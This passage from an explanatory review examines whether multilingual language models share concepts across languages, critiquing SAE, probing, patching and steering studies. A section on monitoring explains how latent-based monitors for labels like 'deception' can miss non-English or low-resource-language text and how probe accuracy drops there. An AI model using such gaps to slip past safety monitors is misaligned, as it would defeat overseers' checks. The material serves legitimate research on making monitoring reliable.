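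Verma and colleagues conclude, by contrast, that models process different scripts through largely separate internal representations. They converted text in nine languages, including Hindi, Russian and Chinese, to Latin letters and compared the language-associated latents in the original and romanised versions. The two sets had an overlap of only about 0.11 in Llama 3.2 1B and 0.25 in Llama 3 8B. Shuffling the words of a sentence had much less effect, leaving an overlap of about 0.60.

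The results probably disagree mainly because the studies counted different latents. Karne counted every latent active on the final token. Verma and colleagues used SAE-LAPE, which filters out most latents for particular concepts, and then selected the remaining latents that were concentrated in few languages.

Both results could hold for the same model. For example, 20 latents might be active on a Hindi sentence, with 17 representing its content and three marking it as Hindi in its usual script. After romanisation, the 17 might still fire while three new latents replace the other three. The overlap between all active latents would then be 17 out of 23, or 0.74, while the overlap between the latents that mark the language would be zero.

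The selection procedure can lower the overlap further. Verma and colleagues selected latents separately for each version of the text, with a cutoff of 98% of examples. A latent that fires in 99% of the original Hindi examples and 97% of the romanised ones could therefore be selected for the original text but not the romanised text, although it behaves almost identically on both. The researchers also romanised all the languages together, so a latent that fires on Hindi as often as before could stop looking specific to Hindi if it now also fires on romanised Bengali and Urdu.

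The texts also differ. People read and write Serbian in both scripts, but they rarely write Hindi or Japanese in the romanised spelling that an automatic converter produces. Verma and colleagues checked whether the models understood such text by having them translate it into English and scoring how close the translations were in meaning to a reference. In Llama 3 8B, romanising the text lowered the score only from 0.75 to 0.67 for Russian, but from 0.72 to 0.42 for Hindi and from 0.67 to 0.14 for Japanese.

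Verma and colleagues take the scores as evidence that poor understanding doesn't explain the low overlap. This is persuasive for Russian, but poor understanding could explain much of the low overlap for Japanese, and for most of the languages in the smaller Llama model.

Their strongest evidence comes from the model's own neurons, which don't depend on a dictionary. They applied a similar procedure to these neurons and again found little overlap between original and romanised text, at most about 0.3 in the middle layers of Llama 3.2 1B. So the dependence on script is probably a property of the model rather than of the dictionary, at least for the units that mark a language. This doesn't show that the model's concepts depend on script to the same degree.

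*RomanLens* (2025) tested concepts more directly with *patching*, which means copying activations from one run of a model into another. The researchers took activations from prompts that asked the model to translate a Hindi word into Italian and copied them into a prompt that asked it to translate a Malayalam word into Italian. They tried this with the Hindi word in its own script and in Latin letters, compared the effects, and concluded that the model encodes the concept similarly in both cases.

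Swapping the methods would be a simple way to test this explanation of the disagreement. If SAE-LAPE found largely different latents for the two Serbian scripts, and the latents active on romanised Hindi overlapped strongly with those active on Hindi in its original script, the choice of latents would be the main cause. If the overlap for romanised Hindi were still low, the model's unfamiliarity with it would be a better explanation.

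### What a missed language means for monitoring

Some researchers hope to monitor models by watching for latents with labels such as "deception" or "violent content". If such a latent does not activate on Serbian text, the monitor reads zero, as it would for harmless text. Karne points out that neither the label nor testing the latent in English alone would reveal this failure.

The failure rate of such a monitor could be lower or higher than the miss rates above. A monitor can read every token, so it might catch a concept mid-sentence even if the latent doesn't fire at the end. But Karne tested only latents that fire in both English and Russian. Someone who picks a latent from English examples might get an English variant, which would miss every Serbian case and could have the same label as a shared latent.

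A model may still represent a concept when a single latent for it is inactive. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports that a model's activations contain information separating harmful from harmless prompts even in languages with little training text, where the model often fails to refuse harmful ones. A monitor that used the whole activation might detect this information even when a single latent is inactive.

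The results of these tests depend heavily on the examples used. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, trained a probe to recognise harmful prompts in English and applied it to nine other languages. They measured the probability that the probe scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. When the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, the result for Qwen2.5 7B was at least 0.977 in every language. When they were harmless requests worded like harmful ones, it was still 0.99 in French and Spanish but fell to 0.79 in Swahili and Telugu and 0.56 in Amharic.

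Poor translation probably doesn't fully explain the drop in accuracy, because Telugu did far worse than Vietnamese although their translations were of similar measured quality. Telugu also needed about eight tokens for each English word. But Hindi needed slightly more tokens than Amharic and lost much less accuracy, so token counts don't fully explain the drop either. Balani and Panda used the layers that worked best in English, which were layer 13 for the easy comparison and layer 23 for the hard one. Some of the drop might therefore come from reading a deeper layer, where Karne's latents also missed Serbian more often.

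Before relying on a latent, a monitoring team would need to test it on parallel examples in every language and script the team has to cover, including harmless texts that resemble the target. Where the latent doesn't fire, the same examples can help the team find others that do, such as a Serbian variant, and monitor all of them together. Each added latent brings its own false alarms, and a threshold that works for English may be too high for Serbian, so the team would have to measure false alarms and misses separately in each language.

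## Tests of whether the model itself uses one concept

A latent can fire in many languages and still have little effect on what the model does. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* examined translation latents in Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. In each model, 22 latents appeared in all four language settings the researchers searched. When the researchers amplified and ablated these latents in a wider range of settings, including some without English, only one latent per model had consistent effects. These latents concern a task rather than a concept like the plural, but they show how much a count of recurring latents can overstate the number that have the same role across languages.

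### What an intervention adds

Ablation tests whether the model's output depends on something in an activation, and steering tests whether adding it is enough to change the output. Activation patching tests whether the model can use an activation from another run.

Ablation and steering can both make a blended latent look like a shared concept. In the earlier example, the plural directions for English, French and Serbian lie at 60 degrees to one another, and verb agreement in each language depends only on the part of its direction that the other two lack. A latent midway between the three contains a little of each of those parts, and ablating it removes a third of each. Agreement then gets weaker in all three languages, much as it would if they shared one direction.

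A better test, which also doesn't need a dictionary, takes a direction from one language and applies it in another. Researchers could subtract the average activation on English singular nouns from the average on English plural nouns, and add the difference to a French activation. French verbs would change in a model with a single plural direction, but not in this example, because the English direction contains nothing that French agreement depends on.

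### Grammatical concepts in 23 languages

Brinkmann and colleagues studied number, gender, tense and other grammatical concepts in Llama-3-8B, which was trained mainly on English, and Aya-23-8B, a 23-language relative of Tiny Aya. They trained a *Gated SAE*, which computes separately which latents fire and how strongly, for the middle layer of each model. The training text was 250 million tokens from The Pile, a mostly English collection.

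Their procedure had four steps:

1. Train a probe for each concept in each language, using sentences in which linguists have annotated the grammar.
2. Estimate how much each latent contributes to the probe's output, and keep the 32 most influential.
3. Compare these lists between languages.
4. Ablate groups of latents and measure how well the probes still work.

The lists overlapped by up to 50%, so about 21 of the 32 latents were the same. One latent was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. In Llama, ablating every multilingual latent reduced the probes' average accuracy to 61%, which is close to chance. Ablating only the most multilingual quarter of them reduced it to 64%.

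Brinkmann and colleagues trained each probe on a single language, and probes for different languages depended on the same latents. This is stronger evidence than firing alone. But a probe is not part of the model, so its accuracy shows what information the activation contains, and the model might not use it. The researchers noticed that some latents with a large effect on a probe did not have a similar effect on the text the model generated.

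They therefore also tested the model's own output by steering the model while it translated between English and French, German or Turkish. For each concept, they picked one latent by hand and set it to a multiple of its highest normal activation. They checked whether the translation changed, for instance from present to past tense. Steering a single latent was often enough to change the intended concept and rarely changed the other grammatical concepts, though for some concepts it often failed.

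In another test on more natural sentences, the researchers had to tune the steering strength for each concept and language. This can hide differences between languages. If a latent's direction had only half as much effect in Turkish as in English, doubling the steering strength in Turkish would make the results look the same.

### How the set-up favours a finding of sharing

Brinkmann and colleagues count a latent as multilingual if it is on the list for at least two languages, so a latent that matters only in Spanish and Portuguese counts, just like one that matters in 15 languages.

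This rule is easy to satisfy when there are many languages. Suppose 15 languages each have a list of 32 latents, drawn at random from 300 that are frequent enough to influence a probe. Any two lists would overlap by only about 6%, yet 79% of the latents on a given list would also be on at least one of the other 14. Ablating the "multilingual" latents would then remove most of the influential ones, and the probes would fail even though the lists barely overlapped. The real lists overlap far more than this, so chance can't explain the whole result, but the 61% figure is still weak evidence of how widely the latents are shared.

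The figure of 64% is more informative, since it comes from the latents that matter in the most languages. However, the researchers ranked latents by effect strength as well as by number of languages, so ablating the top quarter might cause most of the damage partly because it contains the strongest latents. A fairer control would ablate equally strong latents that matter in only one language, if there are enough of them.

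The English training text also makes overlap more likely. The dictionary has eight times as many latents as the activation has entries, or about 33,000. By the frequency rule from the earlier section, a concept needs to occur about once in 33,000 tokens to have an even chance of getting its own latent. If 5% of Turkish tokens are past-tense verbs and Turkish makes up 0.01% of the text, a Turkish past-tense verb occurs only once in 200,000 tokens, so the dictionary would probably have no latent for it. The Turkish probe could then rely only on latents learned from other languages, and its list would overlap with theirs whether or not the model uses one concept.

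A Turkish-specific part could instead be in the remainder that the dictionary doesn't reconstruct. Brinkmann and colleagues replaced Llama's activations with the reconstructions and scored the result on a scale where 1 means no harm to the model's predictions and 0 means as much harm as deleting the activations. The score was 0.93 in English and French, 0.85 in Turkish and 0.81 in Chinese. Training a probe on the remainder alone would show how much grammatical information it contains in each language.

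Brinkmann and colleagues found about as much overlap in Llama as in Aya, and concluded that a model can learn equally general grammatical concepts from unbalanced text. But both dictionaries were trained on the same mostly English text, which could have made the two models look more alike than they are. This objection applies less to the steering results, because a lack of Turkish latents can't by itself make an English-trained latent change the tense of a Turkish sentence.

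### Swapping concepts and languages in Claude

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million latents and grouped related latents by hand. In their account, the model combines an operation (find the opposite), an operand ("small") and a language. Of the 27 latents in the groups they call multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in the simplified diagram for every language.

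They then replaced each of the three parts in turn:

| Part replaced | Replacement | What the model produced |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Latents for synonyms, from an English prompt | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Operand | Latents for heat, from an English prompt | An opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| Language | Latents that identify a different language | The opposite of "small" in that language |

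The first two swaps are close to the test described above, because the replacement latents came from English and worked in French and Chinese. If the model had entirely separate concepts of "synonym" in French and English, the English latents should have had no useful effect on a French prompt.

It is harder to judge how much the languages share. For the synonym swap, the researchers had to set the latents to six times their activation in the original English prompt. At that strength, latents that were only a quarter as effective in French as in English would still have one and a half times their normal English effect. The swap could therefore succeed even if the languages share fairly little.

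But the swap began to work at about four times the original activation in every language. If the English latents had been only half as effective in French, the swap should have needed about twice the strength there. The similar thresholds are better evidence of a common mechanism than the swap's success is.

Lindsey and colleagues also found that the latents promoting words for "large" often had a stronger direct effect on English words than on French or Chinese ones. Words in other languages depended more on additional latents specific to the output language. The researchers describe this as a multilingual representation with English as the default output.

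These experiments cover a few simple prompts. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the published cases come from that quarter.

### Does a larger model share more?

Lindsey and colleagues also measured sharing on a broader range of text. They took paragraphs on various topics, had Claude translate them into French and Chinese, and recorded every latent that fired anywhere in each version. The Jaccard overlap between translations was highest in the middle layers. It was higher in Haiku than in a smaller model, particularly between Chinese and the other two languages. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, reports that Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as the smaller model does.

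The comparison involves two dictionaries as well as two models. Lindsey and colleagues don't name the smaller model, but it may be the 18-layer research model in their companion paper. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how they trained dictionaries for that model and for Haiku:

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Number of latents | 300,000 to 10 million | 300,000 to 30 million |
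| Tokens for the largest training run | About 3 billion | About 16 billion |
| Type of text | Pretraining | Pretraining and fine-tuning |
| Sparsity penalty | The same for every size | Higher for larger dictionaries |

If the researchers compared the largest dictionaries, the difference in size should have lowered Haiku's overlap relative to the smaller model's, because a larger dictionary has more room for per-language variants, which reduce overlap. Haiku's overlap was still higher. However, the smaller model probably represents fewer things, so its 10 million latents might leave more room for splitting than Haiku's 30 million. The sparsity penalties and the training text could also have shifted the overlap by an unknown amount.

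The finding is plausible, but the factor of two comes from comparing different dictionaries, so it doesn't measure how much more the larger model shares. Anthropic already has dictionaries of several sizes for both models. If Haiku had the higher overlap at every size, and at similar values of L0, the difference in dictionaries would be a much less likely explanation. Trying the synonym swap in both models would test whether the larger one also uses its concepts more uniformly.

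Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, later examined another concern about the overlap measure, having noticed that overlap was higher for longer texts. Spurious activations or flaws in the dictionary might explain this, or the model might build up a fuller understanding as it processes more text. The last sentences of English and French versions of a paragraph overlapped more than the first sentences did, whereas the last sentences of unrelated paragraphs overlapped less than the first.

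Jermyn and Gurnee favour the second explanation because accumulated spurious activations should also have raised the overlap between unrelated sentences. They present the work as preliminary. It supports using overlap within one model but doesn't address comparisons between dictionaries.

### Averaging a word over languages

*Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) tested for shared concepts without a dictionary. The researchers gave Llama 2 7B prompts with five example word translations, followed by a new word to translate.

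In their first experiment, the source prompt asked for the German word for "book" in Italian, and the target prompt asked for the French word for "lemon" in Chinese. They copied the activation on the last token of the source prompt into the target prompt, one layer at a time. The model's answer depended on the layer:

| Layers patched | Most likely answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
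| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 16–31 | "Book" in Italian |

So the output language reaches the last token before the concept does, and the model can change one without changing the other. This doesn't show whether the model represents "book" independently of language and then expresses it in Italian, or has a German concept of "book" and a separate procedure for translating German concepts into Italian.

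To distinguish them, Dumas and colleagues averaged the activations for "book" on words in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. They put the average in place of the French word for "lemon" and let the model translate it into Chinese. If the activation for a concept $C$ in language $\ell$ is a sum $z_C + z_\ell$, the average over $k$ languages is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(z_C + z_{\ell_i}\right) = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\ell_i}$$

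Averaging keeps the concept in full, while the language parts partly cancel or dilute each other. The average of five perpendicular language parts of equal length is 45% as long as each one. If the model instead needed a French concept to translate from French, the average should be useless, because no French word went into it.

When Dumas and colleagues patched in an activation averaged across languages, the model translated the concept into Chinese and gave the correct words a higher probability than when they patched in the activation from a single language. Averaging over different prompts in the same two languages did not produce this improvement. They found the same improvement from averaging across languages in several other models, including Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Aya 23 8B.

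The improvement has other possible explanations. One of the five source words was in Chinese, the language of the answer, so a fifth of the average came from the word the model had to produce. Averaging may also resolve ambiguity. German *Bank* can mean a bank or a bench, and the words in other languages would settle which one is meant.

A second experiment avoids the problem with the Chinese word. The researchers inserted the averages into prompts that asked for a definition. When the definition was in English or French, none of the source words were in that language. The resulting definitions were still about as close to the reference definitions as those from ordinary prompts, or closer.

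Together, these experiments are good evidence that the models can use a representation that several languages share. Dumas and colleagues tested only simple concepts, mostly things one can draw, and not words such as German *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of being alone in the woods. They acknowledge that concepts and languages might be entangled in subtler ways.

### Copying the state at one position

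In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer looked for sentences that a model translated well in one direction but badly in another, for example well from Hindi to English but badly from Kashmiri to English. They copied the activation on the last token of the prompt from the successful run into the failing one, changing a single layer each time.

They also patched in the activation from a successful translation of a different sentence. If both patches have the same effect, the patch supplies something general, such as the output language, but if only the patch from the matching sentence helps, it supplies that sentence's content.

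In Gemma 3 4B, the two could be told apart by layer:

- **Layer 16:** patches from runs that translated into English switched the output to English, and the wrong sentence worked as well as the right one.
- **Layer 17:** the right sentence improved the content of the translation, while the wrong sentence made it worse.
- **Layer 24:** patches began to affect the choice between closely related languages such as Norwegian and Swedish, though they rarely changed it.

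A multiple-choice reading test gave the clearest evidence that the patched activations carry content. The model had answered each question correctly in one language and wrongly in another. When activations from the correct run were patched into the incorrect one, accuracy was 22% at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. With activations from a different question, accuracy stayed near 26%, about chance. Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same order of stages at different layers.

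This demonstrates that a state computed from text in one language can work in another, but not that the model represents the text itself in the same way in both. By layer 17, the copied state may already contain the answer "B", which is the same letter whatever the language of the passage. In translations into English, the state may already contain the next English word. The averaging experiment is more relevant to shared concepts because it replaces the activation on the word the model has to translate.

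Qian and Scherrer also tried to reproduce the switch to English with latents from Gemma Scope 2, using dictionaries of about 16,000 and 262,000 latents. Patching in full activations produced 76% to 97% English outputs at the layer where the switch began, but the proportion stayed between 0% and 5% when they changed selected latents instead. Anyone who tested only these latents could have wrongly concluded that this activation has no control over the output language.

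A few dozen latents captured more than 90% of the difference between Norwegian and Swedish at layers 24 and 25, but patching these latents or the full activations didn't reliably change the output language. The researchers caution that a failed patch doesn't prove a signal is absent, because the model may hold it at other tokens or spread it over several layers.

### Matching latents in separate models

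Suppose someone trains one language model on English only and another on French only. The two have no parameters in common, so they can't share any representations. Both would still benefit from representing numbers, quotation marks and questions, and a dictionary for each could contain latents for them. If the first model read a set of English sentences and the second read their French translations, the two "number" latents would fire on the same sentence pairs.

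Zhou and Salhan (2025), in *Linguistic Universals*, propose a way to measure matches between SAE latents from models of different languages. They plan to use Goldfish, a collection of monolingual models that share one architecture and cover 350 languages. They would train a separate SAE for each model they compare, run parallel sentences through the models and pair the latents whose activations correlate best. They expect latents for punctuation and numerals to match across languages. The paper does not report results.

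Zhou and Salhan cite a 2025 comparison by Lan and colleagues, who found that SAEs for different English models had very similar feature spaces. So dictionaries can resemble each other even when the models share no parameters. Zhou and Salhan ask whether this also holds for models trained on different languages, and *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) examines the question using Goldfish and larger monolingual models.

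Such matches would be a useful baseline for multilingual models. If a French latent and an English latent in a multilingual model correlate at 0.6 on parallel text, but latents from two monolingual models correlate as strongly, the correlation is no reason to think that the multilingual model connects its two latents. The baseline must also account for chance. Two rare latents that each fire on a single sentence would correlate perfectly if it happened to be the same sentence, so Zhou and Salhan plan to repeat the matching with the sentences shuffled.

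A single latent that fires in both languages is a different case because it adds the same direction to the activation in each language, which can't happen across two separate models. But a single latent can still cover two representations that are separate in the model, as the blended plural latent illustrates.

### Combining the latents with an intervention

*Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* asks whether features are "functionally interchangeable, not just geometrically similar".

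The 2026 paper concerns reasoning in several languages, but the same question applies to a single concept. Researchers can answer it by intervening with a direction taken from one language and testing the effect in another. The table combines the outcome with the dictionary's contents.

| | The intervention transfers | The intervention does not transfer |
|---|---|---|
| **One latent for all languages** | The languages have a common part that the model uses, and the latent probably reflects it | Probably false sharing: the latent blends separate representations, or the model uses a common one in only some languages |
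| **Several per-language latents** | Probably false separation: the dictionary has divided something that the model uses in common | The model probably uses separate representations |

The conclusions in the left-hand column are more secure than those in the right. An English plural direction is unlikely to produce French plural verbs by accident if it leaves other things unchanged and random directions of the same length have no such effect. A failure could mean that the researchers chose the wrong layer, token or strength. They can check this by applying a direction from French sentences to other French sentences. If the French direction works there and the English one doesn't, the failure is evidence that the model uses separate concepts for the two languages.

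With several latents, transfer adds what stitching can't supply: evidence that the model uses their common part.

Transfer along a common direction does not rule out language-specific parts. In the earlier illustration, the activation for a concept is $c + e\,u_i$. If French verb agreement responds to both $c$ and the French part, in the same proportions, then a French plural direction has an effect of $1 + e^2$, while an English one has an effect of 1 because it supplies only $c$. The English direction is therefore 80% as effective as the French one if $e = 0.5$, and 50% as effective if $e = 1$. Either could be enough to make a singular verb plural, in which case an experiment that only counts changed verbs would score both as complete transfer.

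A more informative measure is the effect of the English direction as a fraction of the effect of the French one at the same strength. Researchers can also test the French part directly by taking the French plural direction, removing its component along the average plural direction of several other languages, and adding what is left to new sentences. If this changes verbs in French but not in Spanish, the model uses a part specific to French alongside the common one.
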